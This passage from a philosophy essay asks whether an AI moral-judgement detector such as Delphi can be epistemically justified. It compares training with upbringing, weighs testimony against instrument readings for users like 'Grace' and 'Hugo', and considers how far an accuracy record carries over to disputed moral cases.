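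An agent's emotions can matter morally, as when someone acts out of spite, but feeling joy hardly makes it more acceptable to buy a puppy from a breeder. If mentioning the buyer's joy can change a model's judgment, the model might do well on ordinary test questions yet lack the stable disposition that Greco requires. The larger models that Saim and Jiang tested were much steadier.

Carter and Harrison's competence accounts concern emotions that a person is able, or has learned, to feel at the right things. An unfeeling detector cannot satisfy them, but its beliefs may still be justified in another way. A similar account could leave out emotion and require only a learned ability to recognise wrongness, which the detector seems to have. That ability may even come partly from emotion, since, as Saim and Jiang point out, feelings often influenced the judgments of the people who wrote the models'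 training text.

### Whether training resembles Tim's demon

The detector differs from Tim, although both are accurate because of someone else. Tim's demon has to intervene on every occasion, whereas a developer can train the detector and then leave, and it will go on judging accurately. It can also judge acts the developer never considered. Delphi matched 86.9 per cent of the crowdworkers' labels on new examples after training on only 0.1 per cent of its collection, so it was not merely storing answers.

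In this respect, training is more like an upbringing. Clara's parents helped make her sensitive to broken promises, but the ability is hers. Teachers can also instil errors, as Ben's parents did, but an accurate ability doesn't belong to the teacher merely because it depended on good teaching.

The detector is harder to distinguish from Tim with a permanent implant, because the surgeon who installed the implant can leave too. One difference is that the implant compensates for an emotional system that remains faulty, whereas training changes the system that does the judging. But training may not do this in every language model. Developers first train a model to continue all sorts of text, some of it cruel and prejudiced, and only later train it to give good answers. If the later training merely suppresses bad judgements that the model would otherwise make, the model is more like Tim with his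 implant. Agent reliabilists then have to ask whether the correction has become part of how the model thinks.

People sometimes keep correcting an AI system after its release. Jiang and colleagues collected questions that Delphi's public version had answered badly, gathered people's judgements about them, and used these to train a version that failed on 0.7 per cent of the human-rights statements instead of 1.3 per cent. One round of such corrections is just more training. But if a company had people check and correct every answer before a user saw it, the accuracy would be due partly to the company, and the system by itself might be as unreliable as Tim is without his demon.

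### What a user is justified in believing

A user can be justified in relying on the detector even if the detector is not justified in believing anything, just as people can learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no beliefs. Suppose Grace manages a care home and uses the detector to judge whether a colleague was wrong to read a resident's letters to check for fraud. It returns a verdict of "wrong". Grace knows that nearly all its previous verdicts of "wrong" were true, so she reasons, as Ines does about her guesses, that this one is probably true too. An internalist can accept her conclusion whether or not the detector has feelings or beliefs.

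But Grace needs to know how often a detector's verdicts of "wrong" are true. If she knows only that it is 95 per cent accurate, she may assume a 95 per cent chance that her colleague did wrong. She would then be far too confident in the detector whose verdicts of "wrong" are true only 68 per cent of the time. The jurors who heard only the error rate of a DNA test made a similar mistake.

Many users know less than Grace does. Vallor and Wu (2020), in *Why Reliabilism Is Not Enough*, argue that people generally adopt reliabilism about machine learning without realising it. Suppose Hugo believes every verdict the detector gives and has never asked about its record. Process reliabilism implies that his beliefs are justified if we describe his method as trusting this detector, but probably not if we describe it as trusting any program that sounds confident. An internalist will ask what ground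 Hugo has in either case.

Hugo might reply that he is taking the detector's word for it. Ganapini (2021), in *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots (Research Summary)*, contrasts testimony with readings from an instrument. According to non-reductionists about testimony, a person may believe what someone tells her without a positive reason to trust the speaker, unless she has grounds for doubt. But to learn the time from a watch, she needs some reason to think that the watch is working. So Hugo may be justified without knowing the detector's record if its answers are testimony, but he is not if they are more like instrument readings.

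In *Reliabilism and the Testimony of Robots*, Wheeler (2020) argues that some robots can testify. He thinks that, on a reliabilist view, testifiers differ from instruments because only testifiers can deceive, and that engineers can design robots that deceive. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, Freiman (2023) argues that conversational AI is neither a testifier nor an instrument, and proposes a separate category of technology-based beliefs.

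Even if Wheeler is right about the classification, it would be strange if the detector's ability to deceive meant that Hugo needed less reason to trust it. People may instead be entitled to believe one another because speakers take responsibility for what they say and others can blame them for lying. A detector probably cannot take responsibility in this way. The classification matters much less for Grace, because a good track record supports testimony and instrument readings alike.

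Grace could also consider the reasons without relying on the record. Zhu and Lazar found that models are good at listing what matters in a dilemma. The detector might list the facts that the resident had asked for privacy and that the colleague could have asked the bank to look for fraud. If Grace sees for herself why these facts make it wrong to read the letters, she would still have a reason for her belief even if the detector proved unreliable.

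A well-written answer can be convincing even when it is wrong. Dillion and colleagues showed that a model's advice can greatly impress readers, but they did not show that the advice was good. According to phenomenal conservatism, Grace has some justification for believing that her colleague did wrong if the answer makes it seem so to her. She may lose that justification when she learns how easily good prose can make a claim seem true.

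### From agreed cases to disputed ones

Researchers can build a detector's track record only from cases whose answers they already accept, but people most want help with cases they disagree about. The source of the disagreement partly determines how far the track record supports a verdict on a disputed case. Long, confusing contracts, for example, may lead people to disagree about whether a company cheated its customers. A detector that is good at recognising simple frauds may well be good at judging this kind of case too, since the same things matter in both.

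People who disagree about assisted dying often agree on the facts but give different weight to choice and to the protection of life. Suppose two detectors are each 95 per cent accurate on cases where people agree, but reach opposite verdicts on every case of assisted dying. If exactly one of them is right each time, their average accuracy on assisted dying is 50 per cent. Because they are equally accurate on the agreed cases, we can't use their records on those cases to tell which detector to trust.

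*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early program, MedEthEx, that illustrates the problem. To train it, a medical ethicist rated how strongly four duties, such as respect for autonomy, applied to each possible response to a case, and said which response was right. The program needed one answer for each case, so it could not learn from two trainers who disagreed. At best it approximated what its trainer would say about new cases. Other medical ethicists might have rejected her answers, her principles or her whole framework.

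A model's certainty is also an unreliable guide. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that larger models' preferences about dilemmas for self-driving cars closely match people's overall preferences but are far more extreme. Where people are divided, a model may choose the same option almost every time.

A record of accuracy can sometimes support conclusions beyond the cases that produced it. Early telescope users could look at distant buildings and then walk over to check what they had seen. This gave them some reason to trust the telescope about the moons of Jupiter, since they also had reason to think it worked the same way at both distances. To trust the detector about assisted dying because of its record, we would need a similar reason to think that whatever makes it accurate about broken promises also makes it accurate about how to weigh choice against the protection of life.

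Researchers could look for such a reason in moral disputes that have ended. For example, they could train a detector only on texts from a time when educated people still disagreed about slavery, and see whether it condemned slavery more firmly than most of those texts did. If it also came closer than its training texts to today's view on many other old disputes, its verdicts on current ones would deserve more weight. But researchers would still be scoring it by today's moral beliefs, so the test could not detect an error that nearly everyone still makes.
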